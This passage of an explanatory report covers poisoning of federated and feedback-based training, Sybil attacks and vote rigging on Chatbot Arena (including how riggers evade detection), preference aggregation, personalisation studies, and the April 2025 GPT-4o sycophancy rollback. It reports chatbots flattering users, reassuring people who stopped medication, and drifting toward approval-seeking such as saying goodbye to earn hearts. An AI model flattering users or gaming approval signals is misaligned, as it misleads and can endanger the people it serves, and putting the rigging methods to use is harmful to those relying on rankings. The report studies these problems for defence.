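Secure aggregation interferes with most of these checks. In the example, the server could compute only the sum of the five changes, 10.6. It couldn't find the median, drop the highest value, or distinguish one phone sending 10 from all five sending about 2.

Clipping still works if each phone clips its own update before sending it, but a hostile phone can skip that step. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning*, a 2026 paper, points out that secure aggregation protects only confidentiality and can't stop a participant from sending a harmful update. The usual solution is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets a phone prove its hidden update is within the size limit without revealing anything else about it.

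Systems that used such proofs were once either slow or easy to disrupt. Some could detect a cheating user but then had to abandon the whole round, so one such user could stop the training. Another could exclude the cheating user and continue, but needed 9 to 13 exchanges of messages between the server and 1,000 phones to compute one sum. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) did this in three exchanges, though each phone had to do about 1.6 times as much computing. Fewer exchanges matter because the server has to wait for slow phones in each one.

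With this system, the phone that sent 10 would fail the check, and the server would leave its value out of the sum. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that hostile participants can still misreport their data within the permitted range, so a phone that sent a dishonest 0.5 would pass. Their system also needs most participants to be honest, and the settings they tested assume that no more than 5% are hostile.

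Google's newer system for Gboard clips the updates inside sealed hardware on the server, so a tampered phone can't skip the clipping. In principle, the same sealed program could also compute a median or look for suspicious users without letting Google's staff see anyone's typing. It is unclear whether Google does either.

### One person with many accounts

Per-user filters, clipping and medians all treat each account as a separate user, but one person can have many accounts. Security researchers call the false accounts Sybils and their use a Sybil attack. Suppose five false phones, each sending 0.5, join the four honest phones from the example. All nine updates are within the clipping limit, so clipping changes nothing and the mean is 0.34. The median is 0.5, the value the attacker wanted, because a median works well against a minority of false accounts but gives no protection against a majority.

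Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026), in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, tested this with ten simulated hospitals that trained a shared model to predict which patients would die in hospital. They compared the median, the trimmed mean and Krum, which picks the single update closest to its neighbours. All three worked while the false hospitals, or Sybils, were a minority, but failed once half the participants were Sybils that trained on real records with the outcomes reversed. Those Sybils' updates were normal in size and looked much like honest ones. Clipping did worse, stopping only Sybils that sent random numbers.

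Another defence is to look for accounts that behave too much alike. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung et al., 2018) proposed FoolsGold, which gives less weight to participants whose updates are unusually similar. This method doesn't require knowing how many attackers there are. In the hospital experiment, this kind of defence stopped Sybils that sent similar updates, but it failed when the attacker varied each update slightly.

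Tertulino and colleagues checked who the participants were by having an authority issue digital credentials to real hospitals and ignoring updates from anyone else. This kept the model's performance intact even when 60% of the would-be participants were false. The credentials couldn't stop a genuine hospital from sending reversed labels, but combining them with taking the median of the updates dealt with both problems.

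Hospitals have licences, but chatbot users usually have only an email address. For them, a developer can at least make false accounts expensive. The best analysis of this comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by asking visitors which of two anonymous answers is better. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, a 2025 study by researchers at Google and several universities, estimated in simulations that an attacker could move a leading model up or down one place with fewer than 1,000 votes. The votes change a ranking and no model's weights, but the economics are the same:

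cost = (N / m, rounded up) × price of an account + N × price of an action + cost of preparation

N is the number of votes or ratings the attacker needs and m the number that one account can give before the site notices or blocks it. Applied to feedback poisoning, an attacker who needs 100 ratings and can give 20 per account needs five accounts. If the developer lowers the limit to 5, the attacker needs 20 accounts, which is more trouble but hardly prohibitive if an account costs nothing. Requiring a phone number raises the price of each one, and a puzzle that is hard for software to solve raises the price of each action. Without any such protection, the study put the whole cost of attacking Chatbot Arena at about $440, nearly all of it preparation. (The site did have some protection at the time, and has added more.)

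A low limit also affects honest people, since the most active users may give the most careful feedback. The study suggests basing the limit on the behaviour of normal users, for example by setting it at the median number of actions.

The site can also compare each person's votes with the usual pattern. This caught attackers who voted at random between the models they didn't care about, but not those who copied the public ranking. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, another study from 2025, found that attackers who cast about a fifth of their votes normally could cut the detection rate to 20% while losing less than 15% of the effect. Spreading the votes over several accounts weakens detection further. According to the Google study, a rich enough attacker could also hire many real people, whom no test for false accounts would catch.

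### Honest users whom the filters remove

Nearly all these defences treat disagreement with the majority as a sign of dishonesty or error. Yin and colleagues assume in their proofs that every device draws its data from the same source, so honest devices differ only by chance. That assumption is reasonable for computers in one data centre but plainly false for people, who speak different dialects and find different things offensive.

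Suppose 40 phones out of 100 send a change of +1 because their owners have started using a new word, and the other 60 send 0. The mean is 0.4, so the model starts to learn the word. The median is 0, so the model doesn't learn it, however long those 40 people keep using it. A trimmed mean that drops 40% from each end also gives 0.

Filters for ratings have the same weakness. If only a tenth of users recognise a phrase as a slur, their labels will look like errors, and a per-user filter may discard everything else they submitted. Ilagan's method could do worse and reverse their labels. A developer can reduce the risk by having someone read a sample of what the filter removes, and by checking whether the users it removes have something in common besides disagreeing with the majority.

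## Combining feedback from users who disagree

Users can disagree honestly, as when a tenth of them hear a phrase as a slur and the rest don't. Filtering out dishonest ratings doesn't settle such disagreements, and a shared model still has to answer everyone. If the developer doesn't deliberately choose which users the model should follow, the formula that combines their ratings into a score determines this by default.

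### How votes become a score

Developers often show a user two answers and ask which is better. The standard reward model, known as the Bradley-Terry model, gives each answer a score and uses the difference between two scores to predict how people will vote:

share who prefer X = 1 / (1 + exp(score of Y − score of X))

Equal scores predict an even split of the votes, and a 1-point lead for X predicts that X will get about 73% of them. Training finds the scores that best fit the votes. If X gets 60% of the votes, the best fit is a lead of log(60/40), or about 0.41.

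Suppose X is worth 1 unit more than Y to each of 60 users, and Y is worth 5 units more than X to each of 40 others. If everyone votes for the answer they prefer, X wins and gets a score 0.41 higher, so training pushes the chatbot towards X. Yet the 40 users would gain 200 units in total from getting Y instead of X, while the other 60 would lose only 60. The votes would have been the same if the 40 had barely cared. A thumbs-up also doesn't record how much someone liked a reply.

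Real users are less consistent, and their inconsistency gives some information about how strong their preferences are. If each person's votes followed the formula above, the 60 with a weak preference would choose X only 73% of the time, while the 40 would choose Y more than 99% of the time. X would then get 44% of the votes and lose. But Y's score would be only about 0.24 higher than X's, although Y is worth 1.4 units more to the average user. The strength of a preference therefore affects the score only to the extent that people with weak preferences sometimes choose the other option.

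Adding up units across people also assumes that a unit means the same to everyone. A person's choices can show they care more about accuracy than about tone, but not that they care more about accuracy than someone else does. Asking for a rating out of 100 doesn't solve this, because one person's 90 may be another's 70. People who know strong ratings count for more also have a reason to exaggerate.

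The assumption is easier to defend when other evidence shows how much users stand to gain or lose. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot for college applicants, most of whom come from well-off families. Most applicants would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training on applicants' votes makes the chatbot mention it less. The majority gains a little, while poorer students lose information they need to work out how to afford college. But the paper also warns that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

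### The Borda count

With more than two answers, a standard reward model trained on enough votes on randomly chosen pairs ranks the answers by their Borda count, as Siththaranjan and colleagues proved. An answer's Borda count, a measure used in voting, is the share of voters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers. The result holds when users differ in ways that aren't included in the reward model's input, as happens when developers pool votes without recording who cast them.

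For example, 60 users might rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, while 40 rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest score, although a majority prefers A to B and a majority prefers A to C. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, lists this among the known failures of the Borda count. It is not obviously a failure here, since B is everyone's first or second choice and 40 people rank A last.

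The influence of C is harder to defend. Without C, A would beat B by 60 to 40, so an answer that nobody ranks first decides which of the others wins. In pooled learning, the answers users compare usually come from the model itself, so a version that often writes a certain kind of bad answer can change which good answer the next version learns to give. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, found the same problem in DPO, which uses no reward model. In one of their examples, raising a third answer's share of the alternatives users see from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, and no amount of extra data corrects this.

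They also show how an answer that nobody feels strongly about can win. Three groups of equal size value summaries of different lengths as follows:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Group 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Group 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium-length summaries have the lowest average value but narrowly win the Borda count, because two of the three groups prefer them to short ones and two prefer them to long ones.

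Honest voters can also do worse than strategic ones. In the example with A, B and C, the 60 users who want A could pretend to prefer C to B. B's count would then fall from 70% to 40%, and A would win with 60%. These users are neither trolls nor attackers, and most of their votes are sincere, so a filter would have trouble catching them.

This matters little when opinions vary by about the same amount for every answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that under fairly mild conditions of this kind, the reward model's ranking matches the ranking by average value. But when an answer divides people much more than the alternatives do, even unlimited votes can't in general reveal its average value, because different sets of preferences can produce exactly the same votes.

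A developer can at least find out where users disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested it on a dataset in which half the votes were about which answer was more helpful and half about which was less harmful, without giving the model labels to distinguish them. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. Using the low end of each answer's predicted range cut this to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. This cautious scoring suits safety, but in ordinary conversation it would penalise any answer that some people love and others dislike.

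### Equal weight for every user

The discussion so far has assumed that every user gives the same number of ratings, but in practice some people rate constantly and many, including most of BlenderBot 3's users, never rate at all. If 10 enthusiasts give 50 ratings each and 90 other users give 2 each, the enthusiasts supply 500 of the 680 ratings, or 74%. Federated averaging has the same bias if it counts every example equally. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki counted examples this way in *PluralLLM* (2025) when they trained a shared model of several groups' preferences.

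The simplest correction is to divide the weight of each user's ratings by the number of ratings that user gave. The 10 enthusiasts would then have 10% of the influence. This is easy to explain and prevents anyone from gaining influence by rating more. But it makes the results noisier, because one careless rating from an occasional user can count as much as 50 careful ratings from someone else. It also makes fake accounts more attractive, since an account that gives one rating has as much influence as the most active user.

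Equal weights can't represent people who never give ratings. The developer could give more weight to underrepresented groups, but would first have to know who belongs to them, which may mean collecting data about income or ethnicity. Equal weights also don't reflect how strongly people feel, as when the 60 users who preferred X and the 40 who preferred Y each had one vote.

Shirali and colleagues argue that the right goal for a single shared model is the highest average value across users, and that giving some people more weight than others needs a strong justification. They proved that anonymous votes aren't enough to find that average. If the developer knows which votes came from the same person, even two votes per person show how much users differ and allow an approximate correction to DPO. If every type of user votes on every pair of answers, DPO-style training can in theory find the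 best model for the average user, but only by discarding every pair on which the types disagree. They proved that no method of this kind can use the discarded pairs. The alternative is to train a reward model for each user, which takes far more resources.

Developers could also ask people to compare three answers at a time instead of two, as Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) recommend in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*.

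### Protecting the worst-off group

A developer can try to raise the value for the group the model serves worst, instead of raising the average. In the example with summaries, a developer following this rule would choose medium length, which gives every group 1 unit, whereas short and long summaries each leave two groups with nothing. The rule appeals to people who worry about minorities, because a large majority can't outvote a small group. But a very small group, or a group of trolls who dislike everything, can determine the result for everyone else.

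The rule also needs information that votes don't contain. People's votes depend only on how much more they value one summary than another, so adding 10 to all the numbers for groups 1 and 3 would change none of their votes. But group 2 would then be the worst off whatever the chatbot wrote, and the rule would choose short summaries. Shirali and colleagues reject the rule for this reason.

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, compared four ways of combining groups' feedback. They used an international opinion survey with 2,554 multiple-choice questions and treated each country as one participant in federated training. A Gemma model with about 2 billion weights had to guess how a typical group would rank the possible answers to a question. Training went like this:

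1. The server sent the model's guesses to every country.
2. Each country's own small model, which had learned from that country's survey results, scored the guesses.
3. The server combined the scores into one reward and trained Gemma on it.

The server combined the countries' scores by taking the average, the lowest, or the highest, or by using an adaptive rule that gave more weight to countries the model had served badly so far. When the scores were similar across countries, the adaptive rule took the average.

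The results below use a score from 0 to 1. A model scores higher when it puts answers in exactly the right place, and the top places count most. The fairness index would be 1 if the model did equally well for every country.

| How the server combined the scores | Fairness index | Average score | Score for the worst-served country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Average | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
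| Lowest | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Highest | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Adaptive | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.45 |

Srewa and colleagues recommend the adaptive rule, which had the best average and the most even results. But the plain average did slightly better for the worst-served country. Training on the lowest score, which is meant to protect that country, did worst of all four, possibly because the lowest score comes from a single country at a time and so gives the model a less steady signal.

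The differences are small, and the paper gives no margins of error. In a second task, where the model estimated how many people chose each answer, the rules performed almost identically. The researchers acknowledge that the countries' answers may have been fairly easy to reconcile. The study also used predicted survey answers, so it shows little about how the rules would work on real users' reactions to a chatbot.

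### Separate models for different groups

A developer could instead sort users into groups and train a model for each, so that no model would have to satisfy people who want opposite things. But each model would learn from fewer people, and the developer would have to work out the groups from users' votes.

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, tested whether the separate models help. They simulated 40 users in four groups, based on whether they wanted answers at elementary or PhD level and in a humorous or serious tone. They trained reward models in several ways, then tuned a copy of each model for each user on that user's votes. The table shows how often the copies correctly predicted which of two answers their user preferred.

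| Group sizes | Starting model | Before personal tuning | After 10 steps of tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | One per group, with the true groups known | 92.2% | 91.5% |
| Equal | One shared model, trained on a central server | 50.5% | 52.2% |
| Equal | One shared model, trained by federated averaging | 50.4% | 93.5% |
| Unequal (15, 15, 5 and 5 users) | One shared model, trained by federated averaging | 61.8% | 61.8% |
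| Unequal (15, 15, 5 and 5 users) | The same, drawing equally on each group | 55.0% | 92.4% |

When the two groups were equal in size, the shared model from federated averaging started no better than chance but ended slightly better than the separate models. Kim and colleagues' explanation is that every copy must learn to tell humorous answers from serious ones to fit its user's votes, and averaging the copies strengthens that ability. Half the copies also learn to favour humour and half to penalise it, and these changes cancel out. The shared model can therefore detect humour but has no preference for or against it, so a little tuning is enough to give it either preference.

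When one side is larger, the changes don't fully cancel and the shared model leans towards the majority. Ten steps of tuning then barely help users in the minority. Drawing equally on each group solved this. Training the shared model for twice as long also mostly solved it, raising accuracy after ten steps to 90.6%.

The advantage was less clear with real people. Kim and colleagues used votes from 34 annotators, whose true groups were unknown, on summaries of Reddit posts. After 240 steps of tuning, accuracy was 64.4% for a shared model that drew equally on groups found by software, 63.0% for an ordinary shared model, and 57.1% for separate models trained for each group the software found. Results varied by several points between annotators, so the two shared models are hard to tell apart. An earlier dissertation, *Global Federated Learning strategies for building efficient personalized models*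 (Kim, 2026), also found that one shared model was a better starting point than several.

These results apply only if the company then tunes the shared model to each user. A company that serves the same model to everyone would get no benefit from one that favors neither side of a disagreement. The experiments also tested reward models, not chatbots.

### One shared model with personal adjustments

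A personal adjustment can be much smaller than a tuned copy of the model. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) represent each user's preferences as a short list of numbers. The software infers these numbers from the user's votes and gives them to the shared model as extra input, so people who disagree can get different answers from the same weights.

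*Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adapted this to federated learning. Half of the simulated users had voted only for helpful answers and half only for harmless ones. GPT-4o judged the trained models' answers against those of an untrained model. With ten users and a model of 0.5 billion weights, the personalised version won 66% of comparisons on helpfulness and 89% on harmlessness, while a version with a single consensus won 49% and 75%. The personalised version kept most of its lead when the groups were split 80 to 20. Personalisation added only 0.18% to the number of weights and made each round of training 18% longer.

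The test conditions favoured the method, because Koo and colleagues set the software to look for two types of preference and there were exactly two. They also warn that extreme personalisation could create filter bubbles and reinforce users' harmful biases. Personal adjustments also require the developer to keep a profile of each user, and a new user has no profile until they have given some feedback.

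### PRISM-X

The best evidence on what real people gain from personalisation comes from Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*. In 2023, 1,500 people in 75 countries had rated chatbots' answers for an earlier study called PRISM. Two years later, 530 of them returned to talk to four versions of Llama, Meta's open model, without knowing which was which:

- the original model, with 8 billion weights
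- a pooled version, trained with DPO on all the PRISM participants' ratings together
- a personalised version, trained on the same ratings but with a small set of learned numbers for each participant, which the software put in front of their messages
- a prompted version, which had no new training but received a written description of the participant

| Version | Share of first replies chosen as best | Rating out of 100, compared with the original | What people would pay per week, compared with the original |
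|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Original | 22.0% | – | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Most of the improvement came from pooling. Personalisation added only about 1.5 points to the ratings, and when people ranked the four versions after a full conversation, the difference between the personalised and pooled versions was small enough to be due to chance. There was little sign that people from 75 countries pulled the shared model in contradictory directions. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people's preferences overlap more than one might expect. The pooled model may also have learned which style suits which subject, and so already adapted to people who ask about different things.

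The poor result for written descriptions is weak evidence about the memory features of leading chatbots, because Kirk and colleagues used fairly small models and didn't optimise the prompts. The prompted version also wrote the shortest replies, and people liked long ones. Each additional 100 characters in a first reply multiplied the odds of someone choosing it by 1.57. After the researchers adjusted for length, the personalised version kept a clear advantage over the original, but the pooled version lost much of its advantage.

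Kirk and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on that person's profile. The simulated users put the four versions in the same order as the real ones did. But they picked the same favourite as the person they were imitating only 32% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Real participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. The simulated users also chose whichever version came first in 45% of cases and whichever came last in 7%, and they avoided subjects such as abortion that real people brought up. Simulations may therefore be good enough to show which method is better overall but not whether it suits a particular person. This is a reason for caution about OpenClaw-RL and other personalisation methods tested only on simulated users.

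Training on people's ratings also changed how the model behaved. Another language model scored the conversations from 1 to 10 on several traits. Compared with the two versions that had no new training, the pooled and personalised versions scored 0.50 points higher on sycophancy, 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking (acting like a friend instead of a tool) and 0.46 higher on specificity. They were also slightly less willing to take a position. With length and the other traits held constant, participants' ratings were 4.9 points higher for each extra point of specificity, 2.3 higher for each point of sycophancy and 1.1 higher for each point of relationship-seeking. Combining votes more fairly would not remove a liking for flattery that many users share.

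## When user approval outweighs other goals: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Many users like flattery, and in April 2025 this became a problem for OpenAI. The company updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version praised people so lavishly that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the short explanation OpenAI posted straight after the withdrawal. On 2 May, the company published a much longer post about the training and the review.

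### From release to rollback

OpenAI started rolling out the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that it had improved "both intelligence and personality". Complaints began almost at once. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". The programmer and blogger Simon Willison's preferred example was a Reddit post by someone whom ChatGPT had encouraged, and whose business idea was, literally, "shit on a stick".

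Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* reports that the model reassured people who said they had harmed animals or stopped taking their medication. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Users posted the replies that shocked or amused them most, so the examples show how bad the model's replies could be but not how often they were that bad.

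Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the written instructions that the software puts in front of every conversation. Willison compared leaked copies of the two versions in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (2025). The old prompt included an instruction to "try to match the user's vibe", while the new one included instructions to be warm but honest and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

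OpenAI later confirmed that the old wording was not the cause, though Willison had blamed it at first. Other observers said the phrase had been in the prompt for much longer. The new prompt was a stopgap that OpenAI could apply within hours because it needed no training. The company says the change removed much of the harm while engineers prepared to restore an earlier model.

OpenAI began the rollback on Monday 28 April and spread it over about 24 hours to keep the service stable. It restored a version from late March, known inside the company as GG, which was less sycophantic than the April update but still sycophantic. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot annoying, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries these included GG. OpenAI did not restore an earlier version because it would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

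### OpenAI's explanation

The April update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback and memory, and more recent training data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes that the ratings probably contributed to the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

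OpenAI called this an "early assessment", and it doesn't seem to have published a later one that isolates the causes. That would require training the update several more times, leaving out one change each time, and measuring how much each version flattered users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, report a firmer conclusion: the teams that analyzed the update found they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. That is plausible, but the report gives no figures and doesn't explain how the teams ruled out the other changes.

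GG was already flattering people in March, which is a reason to doubt that the new reward signal was the whole cause. OpenAI's two posts are also hard to reconcile. The first describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a normal part of how the company teaches its models, while the second lists them as an addition in April. Willison was surprised that the ratings seemed to be new to training, because OpenAI had been collecting them for a couple of years. Perhaps they had influenced earlier versions less directly. Users' ratings probably contributed to the April failure, but the popular summary, that the thumbs-up button turned ChatGPT into a flatterer, goes beyond the evidence.

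### How a small change in weight can tip a model

OpenAI has not published its reward formula, but an example with invented numbers can illustrate how its explanation could work. Suppose each answer gets two scores between 0 and 1, one from the primary reward and one for user approval, and training uses a weighted average of the two.

| Answer | Primary reward | Approval | Total with approval at 20% | Total with approval at 30% |
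|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Flattering | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

The flattering answer loses 0.10 on the primary reward and gains 0.30 on approval. The weight at which the two answers tie is

break-even weight = loss / (loss + gain) = 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.30) = 25%

Flattery earns the higher reward when user approval makes up more than 25% of the total weight. The developer can pass that threshold without reducing the weight of the primary reward. Adding approval at 40% of the primary reward's weight gives it 0.4/1.4, or about 29%, of the total.

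A lead of 0.02 sounds too small to matter, but reinforcement learning can turn it into a large change in behaviour. Developers usually include a KL penalty, which charges the model for moving away from the probabilities it started with. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the standard formula for where such training ends up if it works perfectly:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(total reward / penalty)

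(The sign ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1.) With a penalty of 0.01, a lead of 0.02 multiplies the odds of an answer by exp(2), or about 7.4. If the model was equally likely to give either answer before training, it then flatters about 12% of the time when approval has 20% of the weight, and about 88% of the time when approval has 30%.

The result depends heavily on the other settings. With a penalty of 0.1, which keeps the model closer to where it started, the same change in weight raises flattery only from 45% to 55%. With the original penalty and a model that initially flattered only 5% of the time, it raises flattery from 0.7% to 28%. Shapira and colleagues point out that training has little effect on questions where the model is already confident of its answer, and the most effect where it is about equally likely to give either answer.

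The same arithmetic shows how changes that pass tests separately can fail when combined. Suppose another change, such as new training data, makes the primary reward worse at detecting flattery and raises the flattering answer's score on that reward from 0.60 to 0.65.

| What the developer changes | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|
| Nothing, with no approval signal | Less than 0.01% |
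| Only the primary reward, which gets worse at noticing flattery | 0.7% |
| Only the approval signal, added at 20% of the weight | 12% |
| Both | 88% |

This is the pattern that OpenAI described, though it doesn't establish that OpenAI's rewards behaved this way.

Meta has published an experiment that varied the weight given to user approval. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which messages would get a heart from Meta AI users. They gave this heart signal three different weights, kept the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3, and released each version of the assistant to a random group of users.

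| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The model said goodbye more often because messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get a heart. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Safety scores slipped as well. The paper's summary says the 28% gain came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with the 16% drop it reports. The gain was also small in absolute terms, at about three extra hearts per 10,000 messages, because hearts were so rare.

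Han and colleagues suggest combining the signals differently, by counting approval only when an answer already scores well on helpfulness. In the invented example, requiring a score of at least 0.65 on the primary reward would exclude the original flattering answer however much users liked it. But the rule would fail once the primary reward became worse at detecting flattery and that answer's score rose to 0.65. Meta had not tried the rule.

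Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that endorses a user's false belief. They prove that the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing such answers also changes the rest of the model's behaviour least. If the flattering answer endorses a false belief and approval has 30% of the weight, the penalty would be 0.02. This would exactly cancel the flattering answer's lead, so the model would still flatter half the time, as it did before training. But the developer needs software that reliably detects endorsement, which is difficult because an answer that politely leaves a user's mistake unmentioned is hard to distinguish from one that agrees with it. Training may also push the model toward answers that the software misjudges.

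### How the update passed OpenAI's review

OpenAI ran its usual checks on the update. Offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, gave generally good results. Safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and the model's answers on topics such as suicide. None of the tests that could delay a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec, its written rules for model behaviour, already discouraged sycophancy, and the company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but that research was not yet part of the release process. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

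The A/B tests also went well. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI had narrowed many candidate versions to a handful and given each to some users. A version that employees called HH was the clear winner. Users preferred its answers and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily.

These results were weaker evidence than they seemed, because OpenAI's A/B tests measure approval partly by counting thumbs up and thumbs down. A model trained to earn better ratings should get better ratings, whether or not it has improved. Meta's researchers had the same difficulty when they used their reward model to grade a bot trained on that model's labels. Counting how many people return doesn't solve this problem. Han and colleagues found that new users of Meta AI who gave hearts to a larger share of its messages on their first day were more likely to be active a week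 or two later, with the odds rising by 8% for every 10 percentage points. If people return to a chatbot partly because it makes them feel good, flattery will raise both ratings and return visits.

Only the people who tried the model by hand had doubts. OpenAI asks experienced staff to talk to each new version and judge whether it feels right, which it calls a "vibe check". Some of them said HH felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the numbers and released the model because users seemed to like it. Its second post called this decision "the wrong call".

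Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI writes that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team, which handles ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to validate users. Three employees told them that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI staff were discussing sycophancy by name before the release, but the company still had no way to measure it.

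A sycophancy test would have helped only if OpenAI had been willing to act on the results. Steven Adler, who once led the company's tests for dangerous capabilities, argued in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025) that OpenAI should certainly have had a sycophancy test, but he also asked what it would have shown. Before the rollback, he had told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning for OpenAI to release a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

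### What OpenAI promised and what it did

In the second post, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It would give more weight to hands-on testing, add sycophancy tests to the release process, improve its A/B tests, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. OpenAI had released HH without much explanation because it expected the change to be subtle, and it now promised to announce even small updates and list their known limitations. In the first post, it had already promised to give users' long-term satisfaction much more weight in training and to let them choose among several default personalities.

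OpenAI has kept some of these promises. It built a sycophancy test and published results in August 2025 in the system card (safety report) for GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default. GPT-5's main model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early A/B tests, the share of sycophantic replies fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. OpenAI made these measurements itself, and it had also used sycophancy scores as a reward signal in training, so some improvement on a similar test was to be expected. On a related issue, Stanford psychiatrists and the organisation Common Sense Media compared the two models in October 2025. They judged GPT-5 better at recognising mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

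Users can now choose a personality, as OpenAI said they would. The promise to block releases is much harder to check from outside, because the public never sees the versions that OpenAI withholds. OpenAI also has not explained how it measures long-term satisfaction or how much that now counts in training. The choice of measure matters a lot because HH did well on daily return visits.

### Harm and lawsuits

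Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, nine of whom were hospitalized and three of whom died. The transcripts described in the investigation suggest that sycophancy contributed to some of these cases. But HH was the default for only about four days, while many of the conversations lasted weeks or months, and some began before HH existed. Any sycophancy that contributed must therefore have come mostly from other versions, including the one OpenAI restored.

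OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had earlier followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the outcomes, because lonely or distressed people may use it more.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that the attorneys general of eight US states filed on 14 October 2026, after Florida had sued in June. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public its products were safe when they were harmful. They also cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulated users to increase engagement. These are allegations, and they concern much more than the April 2025 update. The known facts about that update support part of the states' argument,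 because OpenAI overrode objections from its own staff to choose a version that brought people back more often. They also support part of a defence, because OpenAI withdrew that version within days even though the users in its trial had liked it.

### Models that learned to manipulate

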